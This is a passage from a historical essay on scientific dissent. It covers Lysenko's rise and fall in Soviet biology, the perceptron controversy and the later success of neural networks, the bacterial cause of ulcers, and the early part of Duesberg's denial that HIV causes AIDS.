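From the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. Borinskaya and her co-authors estimate that about 6 million people died in the 1932–33 famine. The government wanted quick results from its scientists. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko promised them in two or three.

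Four Soviet experts said in 1929 that vernalization was promising but needed thorough testing. The government ordered farms to start using it in 1931 anyway. Historians disagree about how Lysenko became famous. They usually credit the Soviet press, but Lukas Joos argues in deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book that newspapers were repeating the views of officials at Ukraine's agriculture ministry. The historian Nils Roll-Hansen gives more weight to the early promise of Lysenko's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*. Vavilov also contributed by assisting Lysenko in good faith, as the agriculture minister had told him to do.

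By 1935 vernalization was plainly failing, and Lysenko blamed saboteurs, which suited Stalin. That year Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. In April 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's new leaders were not supporting him properly. The state shot the academy's president and two deputies soon afterwards, and Lysenko became president in 1938.

Geneticists defended their subject at public debates in 1936 and 1939. But in June 1939 Lysenko and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov's public statements were anti-Soviet. The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

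The geneticists nearly recovered after the war. Foreign colleagues helped by publishing criticism of Lysenko, and some Soviet officials took it seriously. But when the Cold War began, this foreign support became a liability. There was also another famine, which killed about 2 million people, and Lysenko again promised a miraculous solution.

This was branching wheat, whose ears divide and so carry more grain. Stalin gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed in late 1946. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow the wheat on farms had failed, but he promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about 20 times the usual yield. In October 1947 he asked Stalin for help against the geneticists. Stalin, who also believed that organisms inherit acquired characteristics, promised the party's support and went over Lysenko's speech himself.

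About 700 people attended the academy's session from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing speech Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined his report and approved it, and the audience rose to applaud. Three of the eight recanted at once and others followed, until only Joseph Rapoport still refused, and the party expelled him.

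### How he fell

Stalin allowed a botanical journal to criticise Lysenko in 1952, but Stalin died the next year, and Lysenko won over the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with new promises of higher yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. The signatories included several of the physicists who ran the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily ignore. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but remained Khrushchev's adviser on farming. Physics institutes began to give geneticists laboratories.

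Lysenko lost his protector when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and his hold on Soviet biology ended in 1965. Many of his supporters kept their posts, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy until 1978. According to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Lysenko kept an experimental farm, where he reportedly fed cows butter and chocolate in the hope of breeding a herd that always gave rich milk.

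### Counting the harm

The harm to scientists is the best documented. The state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 members between 1936 and 1938. In autumn 1948, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, estimated that several thousand people lost their jobs, rank or leadership posts after the session. Officials also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms.

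Lysenko was not responsible for all of this. Stalin's Great Purge killed people in every profession, and nobody knows exactly how many geneticists it killed or how many would have survived without Lysenko's accusations. But Borinskaya and colleagues think his complaint to Molotov led to Vavilov's arrest.

The amount of food lost because of Lysenko is even harder to estimate. The famine of 1932 and 1933 came soon after farms began using vernalization, but Borinskaya and colleagues blame it on collectivisation, grain seizures and drought, and treat it as a cause of Lysenko's rise.

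Soviet science also lost knowledge. In the 1930s the geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky proposed controlling insect pests by releasing insects with rearranged chromosomes, which would disrupt the wild population's breeding. *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly* says that the proposal went nowhere amid the political turmoil, decades before others used similar ideas.

### Whether epigenetics vindicates him

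Two books published in Russia in 2014 presented Lysenko as a great scientist. The government subsidized one, by his former student Pyotr Kononkov. The other was by Lev Zhivotovsky, a respected population geneticist, who called him a pioneer of epigenetics. The historian Loren Graham examines this revival in his book *Lysenko's Ghost* and in a paper drawn from it. MIT Technology Review's *When Biology Meets Ideology* (2016) reports his view that the revival is mainly politically motivated.

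Epigenetics is the study of changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence. A cell can silence a gene by attaching chemical tags called methyl groups to it. Stress or diet can affect such tags, and some studies suggest that the effects last for several generations. Graham (2016), in *Epigenetics and Russia*, cites research on the descendants of people who survived famines in Sweden and the Netherlands. If such effects are real, organisms do sometimes inherit acquired characteristics, as Lysenko said.

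Graham replies that many biologists believed this before Lysenko and tested it better. Lysenko's own contribution was the claim that he had a way to turn one species into another, and nobody has reproduced that result. Epigenetics also depends on the molecular biology of genes, and Lysenko was still advising Soviet biologists not to use molecular biology in 1974, two years before he died. Geneticists made the relevant discoveries. *Population epigenetics* credits the geneticist R. A. Brink with describing a heritable change of this kind in maize in 1956.

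Vernalization is epigenetic, but its effect isn't inherited in thale cress, a weed that plant geneticists study closely. A gene called *FLC* prevents the plant from flowering. A long cold spell changes the packaging of the DNA at that gene and switches it off. The gene stays off as the plant's cells divide, so the plant can flower in spring. *LEAFY COTYLEDONs* describes how other genes switch *FLC* back on in the embryo, so the next generation needs its own winter, contrary to what Lysenko claimed.

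The reset can fail, as in the mutant plants described in *Environmental perception and epigenetic memory*, which do not fully switch *FLC* back on. Iwasaki (2015), in *Chromatin resetting mechanisms preventing transgenerational inheritance of epigenetic states*, concludes that most epigenetic changes caused by the environment are temporary, though plants may pass on some of them. So *The conversion of spring wheat into winter wheat and vice versa* (2010) reasonably asked whether Lysenko's wheat conversions might have been real. But if winter wheat containing a few spring grains were sown in spring, only the spring plants would set much seed, and the next crop would look converted. To rule this out, Lysenko would have needed pure seed and careful counts.

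The revival has made good research harder. The famine during the siege of Leningrad killed perhaps a million people, far more than the famines in Sweden and the Netherlands. Graham could find no study of its effects on later generations. V. S. Baranov, an expert on the survivors' health, told him that nobody wanted to do one because it might seem to support Lysenko. This is a better example of Huw Price's reputation trap than cold fusion, because the question is open and researchers avoid it for reasons that have little to do with failed experiments.

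### What the agreement was worth

Lysenko was a dissenter in 1930, but by 1948 his views were official Soviet science. After that, Moscow geneticists who still believed in genes were the dissenters, and they were right. The same dispute therefore counts as a failed or a successful challenge depending on which year and country we start from.

Of the 56 speeches in August 1948, 48 supported Lysenko. They were almost no evidence for his theory (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because most of those speakers knew what had happened to Vavilov and would have supported Lysenko whether he was right or wrong. The eight who defended genetics were taking a risk, so they were probably sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Complaints of persecution didn't show which side was right either, because Lysenko's supporters also said that geneticists had oppressed them.

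Better evidence came from people who could disagree safely, or who had a motive to agree and didn't. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a communist who had worked in the Soviet Union, opposed Lysenko from the mid-1930s. Politics also influenced foreign opinion. Some left-wing Japanese scientists welcomed Michurinist biology, while anti-communists had political reasons to condemn it. But Lysenko had little standing even among foreign biologists who shared his belief in the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

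Some Soviet scientists' public support for Lysenko did not match what they wrote or did in private. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". The wheat breeder Pavel Lukyanenko credited Michurinist biology for a successful variety that he had bred by genetic methods. An outsider could not have read the diary, but could have asked what happened to people who disagreed. After Stalin died and the danger eased, researchers and farm workers sent the authorities a great many letters criticising Lysenko.

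## Neural networks, a challenge vindicated within AI research

Like the Soviet geneticists, neural network researchers spent decades on the losing side and turned out to be largely right, though they faced nothing like the same persecution. Their dispute was about how to make a machine intelligent. To get a computer to recognise handwritten letters, for example, a programmer can write rules, such as that a capital A has two sloping strokes with a bar between them. Or the programmer can show the computer thousands of labelled letters and let it adjust itself until it gets them right.

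Researchers in symbolic AI represented knowledge as symbols and wrote rules for manipulating them. Two of their leaders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that a system of this kind has "the necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence, as *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts. Neural network researchers instead built machines from many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learn by changing the strength of the connections between them. If this approach was right, symbolic AI researchers were using the wrong method for much of what they were trying to do.

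### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published his first important papers on a learning machine called the perceptron. Each output unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The learning procedure raises the weights on the active inputs when a unit should have fired but didn't, and lowers them when it fired by mistake. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights solves a problem, the machine will find one after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who became his chief critic, did not believe this at first, but it proved to be mathematically correct.

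The US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which funded the work, presented it to the press that July. A simulated perceptron correctly classified squares as being on the left or right of its field of view 97 times out of 100. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that Rosenblatt complained about such coverage and compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But Rosenblatt himself wrote in 1959 that the perceptron was the first machine capable of original ideas.

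The demonstration was less impressive than it sounded. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped, so it could not recognize a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. Rosenblatt openly acknowledged this, and in 1962 he published a list of 15 unsolved problems, including how to train a perceptron with more than one layer of adjustable connections.

Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx, and the two argued fiercely at conferences. Minsky had worked on neural networks himself. In 1963 the mathematician Seymour Papert joined him at MIT, and they set out to prove what perceptrons could not do. Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the project, and said they thought networks were drawing money and effort away from better research.

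### What one layer cannot do

The standard example of a perceptron's limits is exclusive-or, which means "one or the other, but not both". A staircase light with a switch at each end works this way. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, and off when both are up or both are down.

Let each switch be 0 when down and 1 when up, with weights *a* and *b*, and let the unit fire if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

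- neither switch up, light off: 0 ≤ t
- first switch up, light on: a > t
- second switch up, light on: b > t
- both switches up, light off: a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* ≥ *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. Training therefore cannot succeed, because no weights satisfy all four conditions.

An extra unit between the switches and the output solves the problem. Each switch connects to this unit with a weight of 1, and the unit's threshold is 1.5, so it fires only when both switches are up. Each switch also connects to the output with a weight of 1, the extra unit connects to the output with a weight of −2, and the output's threshold is 0.5. The output's total is 1 when one switch is up, which turns the light on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are up, which leaves it off. Network researchers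 already knew this in the early 1960s but had no good way for a machine to learn the weights leading into such a unit.

Rosenblatt's machine had middle units, but their connections to its 400 input points were fixed, and it could learn only the weights after them. A fixed unit connected to two points could handle exclusive-or for those points, so in their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert asked what happens as the picture gets larger. Telling whether an odd or even number of points is lit amounts to exclusive-or with many inputs, and they proved that this requires at least one middle unit connected to every point in the picture.

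They also studied whether a perceptron can detect whether a figure is all in one piece when each middle unit takes input from only a small patch. Their simplest proof has the same structure as the exclusive-or example. It starts with a figure in two pieces. A change at either end would join them, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. Each change alone has to push the perceptron's total above the threshold, so both together push it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

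An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't do them at a glance either, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. That was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, but it was little help to anyone who wanted a practical machine.

These theorems did not cover networks that could learn in several layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to such networks was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

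### Whether one book killed the field

The usual story is that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* halted neural network research. *RcTorch* (2022), a paper on neural network software, says that Minsky's proof and the gap between promise and performance started the first "AI winter", a period when interest in the field collapsed. Minsky told much the same story in 1981, saying that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book put a stop to them.

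Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave put the start of the decline in neural network research before 1969. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and switched to robotics. Bernard Widrow, who led another major project, had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, where his learning method worked well. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, but Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. Denicoff's office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend hundreds of thousands or millions and had chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

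The decline began several years before the book appeared, so the book can't have caused it. But Minsky had been making some of the book's arguments in public since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks they had done considerable damage by the mid-1960s. The criticism helped to end the first period of research, along with unsolved technical problems and a shortage of money, and the book completed the decline.

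People also read more into the book than Minsky and Papert had proved. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the rise of symbolic AI produced the "official" reading, in which the two had shown that researchers should abandon neural networks. In 1976, Newell and Simon cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic theory. That was weak evidence, because symbolic researchers controlled most of the money by then and few people had the means to develop a competing hypothesis.

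The critics had good reasons to think that the perceptron was stuck. Even Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research and defended him against his critics, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Olazaran therefore goes too far when he says that nothing made the critics' case more rational than the defenders'. But the critics had much weaker reasons to think that networks with more layers would be stuck too.

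### Back-propagation and the lean years

In the 1980s several groups found that they could train networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections by back-propagation. The method starts by running an example through the network and measuring the error in the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Each weight then moves in the direction that reduces the error:

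new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

A weight in an early layer affects the output only through later units, so the method multiplies the effects along each path and adds the results. If a small increase in a weight raises a middle unit's output by half as much, and a rise in that unit's output lowers the final output by twice as much, the weight's effect along that path is 0.5 × −2, or −1. The method works only if the units respond gradually. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly between off and on, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect.

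Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's that it will find a solution if one exists, and it disappointed its supporters at first. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that networks with many layers should have given the best results but proved very hard to train. They say many researchers concluded that the task was too difficult, when the real trouble was that such networks needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

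Neural network research was out of fashion for much of this time, but other scientists did not shut out the people doing it. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States worked on networks, and much of this research moved into psychology and neuroscience. Grossberg complained of political hostility from Minsky and Papert, yet he was a professor at their university from 1967 to 1975. In 1973 James Lighthill's review of AI for a British research council gave as much attention to brain-like networks as to symbolic AI.

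Interest fell again in the 1990s. By the early 2000s, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were part of a small group still committed to neural networks, according to an announcement reproduced in DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*. Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* says that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, supported them and paid for a community of students and collaborators.

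Prejudice against neural networks did hurt the researchers who worked on them. Krizhevsky and his co-authors say that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The rejection came at about the time of the result that changed most researchers' minds.

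### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million hand-labelled photographs. The organisers of an annual competition supplied about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, to train the competing programs, then tested the programs on new photographs. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none of the five was correct.

In 2012 the network entered by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton had an error rate of 15.3% on photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

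The network had eight layers of learned connections and 60 million adjustable numbers. Rosenblatt's first machine had 512 middle units and eight outputs, which allowed at most 4,096 adjustable connections between them, nearly 15,000 times fewer. Training took five or six days on two graphics processors, video-game chips that do many calculations at once. The depth mattered, because removing any one of the first five layers made the results worse, though each held no more than 1% of the adjustable numbers. Krizhevsky and colleagues also used simpler units that learned several times faster, and they enlarged the training set with shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph.

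The contest result was neither a fluke nor peculiar to photographs, because the same general method went on to work elsewhere. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which is otherwise sceptical of AI researchers' predictions, credits deep networks with all the major AI advances of the previous decade, including speech recognition, translation, chatbots, game playing and protein folding.

### What the success settles

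Neural network researchers mainly claimed that a machine could learn from examples to do things nobody knew how to write rules for. They were right for a wide range of tasks. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but their guess about networks with more layers was wrong.

Rosenblatt was wrong about some things. He said in 1958 that instant speech translation was only one difficult step away, but it took about half a century. He also presented his approach as an alternative to the digital computer, but neural networks succeeded on digital chips. Minsky was overconfident too. He predicted in the 1960s that researchers would substantially solve artificial intelligence within a generation, so overconfidence did not indicate which of them was right.

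Learning also did not replace design completely. The winning network in 2012 was convolutional, meaning it looked for the same small patterns all over the picture. Its designers built in the assumptions that nearby points belong together and that an object can appear anywhere, and they said that a network needs "lots of prior knowledge" of this kind. The result does not settle whether brains learn in a similar way, or whether systems that combine networks with explicit rules would do even better.

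It is debatable whether this overthrew a field. Researchers had to give up the belief that hand-written rules were the main route to machine intelligence, and most vision specialists had to change how they worked. But the challenge overturned relatively few established results, and the logic and search methods of symbolic AI still work. Neural networks had also been part of AI research since its early years.

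Recognition came late. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Hinton called the award "sort of an acceptance" that "this stuff isn't crazy", according to the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) then gave Hinton and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prizes show that the critics had lost, but the networks' success in practice is better evidence of that.

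### Three winners who disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun each backed an unpopular method for decades and were right, so people naturally give extra weight to what they say about AI now. But Hinton and Bengio have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun thinks such fears are badly exaggerated.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share the same success with neural networks, so it is almost no evidence about which of them is right about AI risk (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Anyone who cites Hinton's record in favour of his warnings has to accept LeCun's as an equally good reason for reassurance. That two of the three are worried adds little, because three is a tiny sample and they worked closely together for years.

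The record lends some weight to all three researchers' views on what networks will be able to learn, since they judged that better than most of their colleagues. Whether very capable systems would be dangerous also depends on what those systems would try to do and how well people could control them, and the success of neural networks did not test anyone's judgement of either. Good judgement on one question may not carry over even to a closely related one. Minsky and Papert understood one-layer perceptrons as well as anyone, but they were wrong about what would happen with more layers.

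## Two disputes over single claims: the cause of ulcers and the cause of AIDS

In the 1980s, Marshall and Warren claimed that a bacterium causes ulcers, and Duesberg claimed that HIV does not cause AIDS. Most specialists at first rejected both claims, but only Marshall and Warren were right. Both claims were narrow compared with Wegener's or Lysenko's, so scope can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. Scope might still explain why doctors took only about ten years to accept the ulcer claim, while geologists took fifty to accept that continents move.

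### The case for acid

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors thought stomach acid caused ulcers by eating into the lining. Karl Schwarz coined the phrase "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910. In the 1940s the surgeon Lester Dragstedt began treating patients by cutting the vagus nerve, which prompts the stomach to make acid, and the operation remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

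The evidence that acid caused ulcers was good. The American doctor Kimball Atwood points out in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that drugs to neutralise or suppress acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs and healed again when they restarted. None of this ruled out a second cause, and with hindsight the relapses look like a sign of one. But a doctor in 1980 could easily explain them by saying the patient still made too much acid.

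### Warren's bacteria

Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach biopsy in 1979. Two years later Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, began working with him. Others had occasionally seen such bacteria for about a century. In 1975 two British researchers found them in 80% of their patients with stomach ulcers, but the only species they managed to grow was probably a contaminant.

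Marshall and Warren had better tools than most of their predecessors. Flexible endoscopes let doctors take fresh tissue from living patients, and microbiologists had learned to grow bacteria that need very little oxygen. But their first 34 cultures failed because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. Technicians left the 35th culture in the incubator over the Easter weekend of 1982, and small transparent colonies appeared. The species was new, and microbiologists later named it *Helicobacter pylori*.

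In *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, Marshall and Warren (1984) reported finding the bacteria in 58 of 100 patients referred for an endoscopy. The bacteria were strongly associated with gastritis, inflammation of the stomach lining. They were present in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation, but in only 2 of 31 with none. Warren had graded the inflammation himself, which could have biased the result, but a second pathologist who graded 40 of the samples blind agreed with him on 36.

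The link with ulcers was weaker. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria, as did 18 of the 22 with stomach ulcers. Four patients had both kinds of ulcer, so 27 of the 31 ulcer patients had the bacteria. But so did 31 of the 69 patients without an ulcer. On these figures, finding the bacteria in a patient roughly doubled the odds of an ulcer, which is useful evidence but far from proof. A British team (Rollason, Stone and Rhodes, 1984, *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*) found spiral bacteria in 42% of 310 biopsies and confirmed the link with gastritis, but found no significant link with ulcers.

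Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind cannot prove cause and effect, and said only that they believed the bacteria were "probably" involved in ulcers. The only ulcer drug that seemed to reduce relapses, a bismuth compound, also killed the bacteria, which was a promising clue.

### What Marshall learned by drinking them

The bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already inflamed. To rule this out, Marshall wanted to satisfy Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a microbe causes a disease. They require a researcher to grow the microbe in pure culture, give it to a healthy host, produce the disease and find the microbe again. Marshall had failed to infect laboratory animals, so in 1984 he had a colleague check that he had a healthy stomach, and then he swallowed about a billion of the bacteria.

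He was fine for five days. He then developed bad breath and morning nausea and began to vomit, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005). A biopsy on the tenth day showed severe gastritis and large numbers of the bacteria. His wife insisted that he take antibiotics.

The experiment made it hard to argue that the bacteria only move into damaged stomachs. It provided much less evidence about ulcers, because Marshall never got one. *Attempt to fulfil Koch's postulates for pyloric Campylobacter* (1985), the published report, records that the inflammation had largely gone by the fourteenth day and proposes only that such an infection might become chronic and make ulcers more likely. The experiment consisted of one man's two-week illness, with no comparison group, though magazine articles have since treated the drink as the moment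 that changed medicine.

### The relapse trials

A much better test was to kill the bacteria and see how often healed ulcers came back. They should come back much less often if the bacteria cause ulcers, but just as often if acid alone does.

In 1988 Marshall, Warren, the microbiologist Stewart Goodwin and others published a trial of 100 patients with duodenal ulcers. Within a year, 84% of healed ulcers returned in patients whose bacteria survived treatment, compared with 21% in patients whose bacteria were cleared. This comparison has a weakness, because patients were not assigned to these two groups at random. Those who took their pills carefully, for instance, might have been more likely to clear the infection and also have looked after themselves better in other ways.

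Later trials avoided the problem by assigning treatments at random. In 1993 Enno Hentschel and colleagues in Vienna gave 104 patients the same acid-suppressing drug and added either two antibiotics or a placebo. Over the following year, ulcers returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. Since both groups had taken the acid drug, the antibiotics must have made the difference.

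These trials took so long mainly because the bacterium is hard to kill. Cliodna McNulty, a microbiologist who worked on it in Britain, recalls that early treatments seemed to clear the infection but that many patients then relapsed. Doctors had to work out which drugs to combine. A large trial of a weak treatment could leave only about a quarter of treated patients free of the bacteria, so it would show little benefit even if the bacteria caused every ulcer.

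In February 1994 a conference of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that ulcer patients who have the infection should get antibiotics along with an acid-suppressing drug. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Acid is still part of the accepted explanation, because it attacks the lining that the infection has weakened.

Ordinary doctors were slower than the NIH panel to accept antibiotics for ulcers. *Delayed Gratification* (Tanenbaum, 2005) cites a study that found only 5% of ulcers in the United States were treated with antibiotics in 1995. The panel may have contributed to the delay by insisting that doctors test for the infection before treating it. The most accurate test was an expensive endoscopy. One specialist also wrote in a leading medical journal that doctors who stayed with acid-reducing drugs "should not be considered old-fashioned".

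### Whether anyone ostracised them

The popular story that the medical establishment ridiculed Marshall and Warren and ignored them for years is based partly on real incidents. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's summary of the 100-patient study for its annual meeting. The editor of *The Lancet* wanted to publish the full paper but had trouble finding reviewers who agreed that it was important. Marshall called his opponents the "Acid Mafia", and one of them, Walter Peterson, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot".

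Atwood challenged the legend in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004), an essay for the magazine *Skeptical Inquirer*. He counted the papers on the bacterium in PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, and found that the number grew almost exponentially after 1983. By 1987 researchers in Africa, China, Peru and the Soviet Union, among other places, had confirmed that the bacterium occurs with gastritis and, less consistently, with ulcers. That year *The New England Journal of Medicine* called the prospects exciting. Atwood thought the remaining delay was simply the time needed to confirm the finding, develop easier tests and show that antibiotics worked better than the safe drugs doctors already had.

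His counts show that researchers didn't ignore the bacterium, but not that they believed it caused ulcers, because the counts include sceptics' papers as well as supporters'. Tanenbaum writes that after a 1983 meeting in Brussels, microbiologists went home and started looking for the bacterium, while many gastroenterologists scoffed. Marshall recalls in *Helicobacter pylori* that it was another five years before journals would print the word "cure" about duodenal ulcers, and almost a decade before the main American journals accepted his explanation as proven. But he had expected everyone to switch to antibiotics within two years, before anyone had shown in a good trial that they worked. Marshall met disbelief, some of it rude, but hospital colleagues supplied him with tissue and laboratory time, and *The Lancet* published his main paper five months after he submitted it.

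John Lykoudis has a better claim to have been ostracised. A general practitioner in a small Greek town, he decided in 1958 that an infection causes ulcers. He treated patients with a pill containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A, and claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost no failures. An American journal rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve the pill, and the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would get his pill and 50 the usual treatment, but the minister refused. Lykoudis died in 1980, before Marshall started work.

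Atwood thinks the authorities probably treated Lykoudis unfairly, though he warns that the account comes from sympathetic biographers. He adds that they might have had little patience because Lykoudis never saw the bacteria, grew them or settled on which species they were. His evidence was his patients' testimony, and he kept no usable record of how each one fared. At the time, it would have been very hard to tell him from the many people who sell a secret remedy and complain of persecution. Even so, refusing a trial of 100 patients is difficult to defend.

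### Whether one study buried the idea

Bacteria had been visible in stomachs since the nineteenth century, but doctors stopped looking for them. The usual explanation is that Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined samples from 1,180 people and reported in 1954 that he had found no bacteria. About half of those people were probably infected, so his method must have failed. He had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly, although an earlier paper he cited had recommended a silver stain.

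The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued that Palmer's study was too influential, and that scientists who share results very freely may all abandon a good idea after one bad experiment. If they communicated less, some would not hear about the experiment and would keep working on the idea.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether there was much interest in the bacterial theory for Palmer's study to end. They searched PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years before his study, and could analyse 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only listed them among other causes. The string "acid" appeared in 145. In a broader search, they found 10 papers mentioning both peptic ulcers and bacteria in the decade or so before Palmer's study, most of them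 not about the bacterial theory, and 13 in the decade after it, so the number of such papers did not collapse.

They suggest several reasons why doctors had already lost interest. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria. Edward Rosenow thought that streptococci from infected teeth and tonsils reached the stomach through the blood, and he recommended removing the source of infection. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, and many people with infected teeth were otherwise healthy. Dragstedt's operation also seemed to work. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress, and some looked for an "ulcer personality".

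The search found mostly American papers and left out other languages, and because it starts in 1943, it cannot show when researchers abandoned the idea. Palmer may also have discouraged people from reviving it later. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the story that one careless study misled everybody, and this removes the best-known historical example for Zollman's argument. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read study attracts critics as well as believers, and that if many people had still been working on stomach bacteria, one of them would probably have noticed the problem with the stain.

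This makes the specialists of the 1950s look more reasonable in one respect, because as far as they knew, earlier researchers had tried the bacterial theory and it had failed. But they were wrong to assume that the failure of Rosenow's version counted against every other version.

### Duesberg's argument

In 1987 Duesberg was far better known than Marshall had been in 1984. He was a professor at Berkeley and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and in 1970 he had helped identify the first known cancer-causing gene in a virus. That virus was a retrovirus, as HIV is. Anyone who judged scientists by reputation would have taken him very seriously.

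Duesberg set out his case in the journal *Cancer Research*. AIDS destroys CD4 T cells, white blood cells that the immune system needs to fight infections. Duesberg pointed out that researchers could find active HIV in only a tiny fraction of these cells, too few, he thought, to explain why patients lost nearly all of them. He also argued that retroviruses usually don't kill the cells they infect, that patients had antibodies to HIV, which normally means the body has a virus under control, and that most patients did not fall ill until years after infection. He concluded that HIV was present in patients but harmless. In later papers he blamed most AIDS in America and Europe on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug doctors used against HIV. He blamed AIDS in people with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, on foreign proteins in the clotting products they injected.

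Some of these were fair questions in 1987, when nobody could explain in detail how HIV destroys the immune system. Two American groups answered one of them in 1995 by measuring how fast the virus multiplies. They found that the low counts had been misleading, because patients who seem well make billions of new virus particles a day while their immune systems replace infected cells almost as fast as they lose them.

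But doctors could test the claim without knowing the mechanism, by comparing people with and without HIV who were alike in other ways.

### The evidence from blood

From 1982, doctors saw AIDS in people who had received blood transfusions and had no other known risk. They included newborns and elderly patients, few of whom could have been taking recreational drugs. When investigators traced a patient's donors, they repeatedly found one with HIV.

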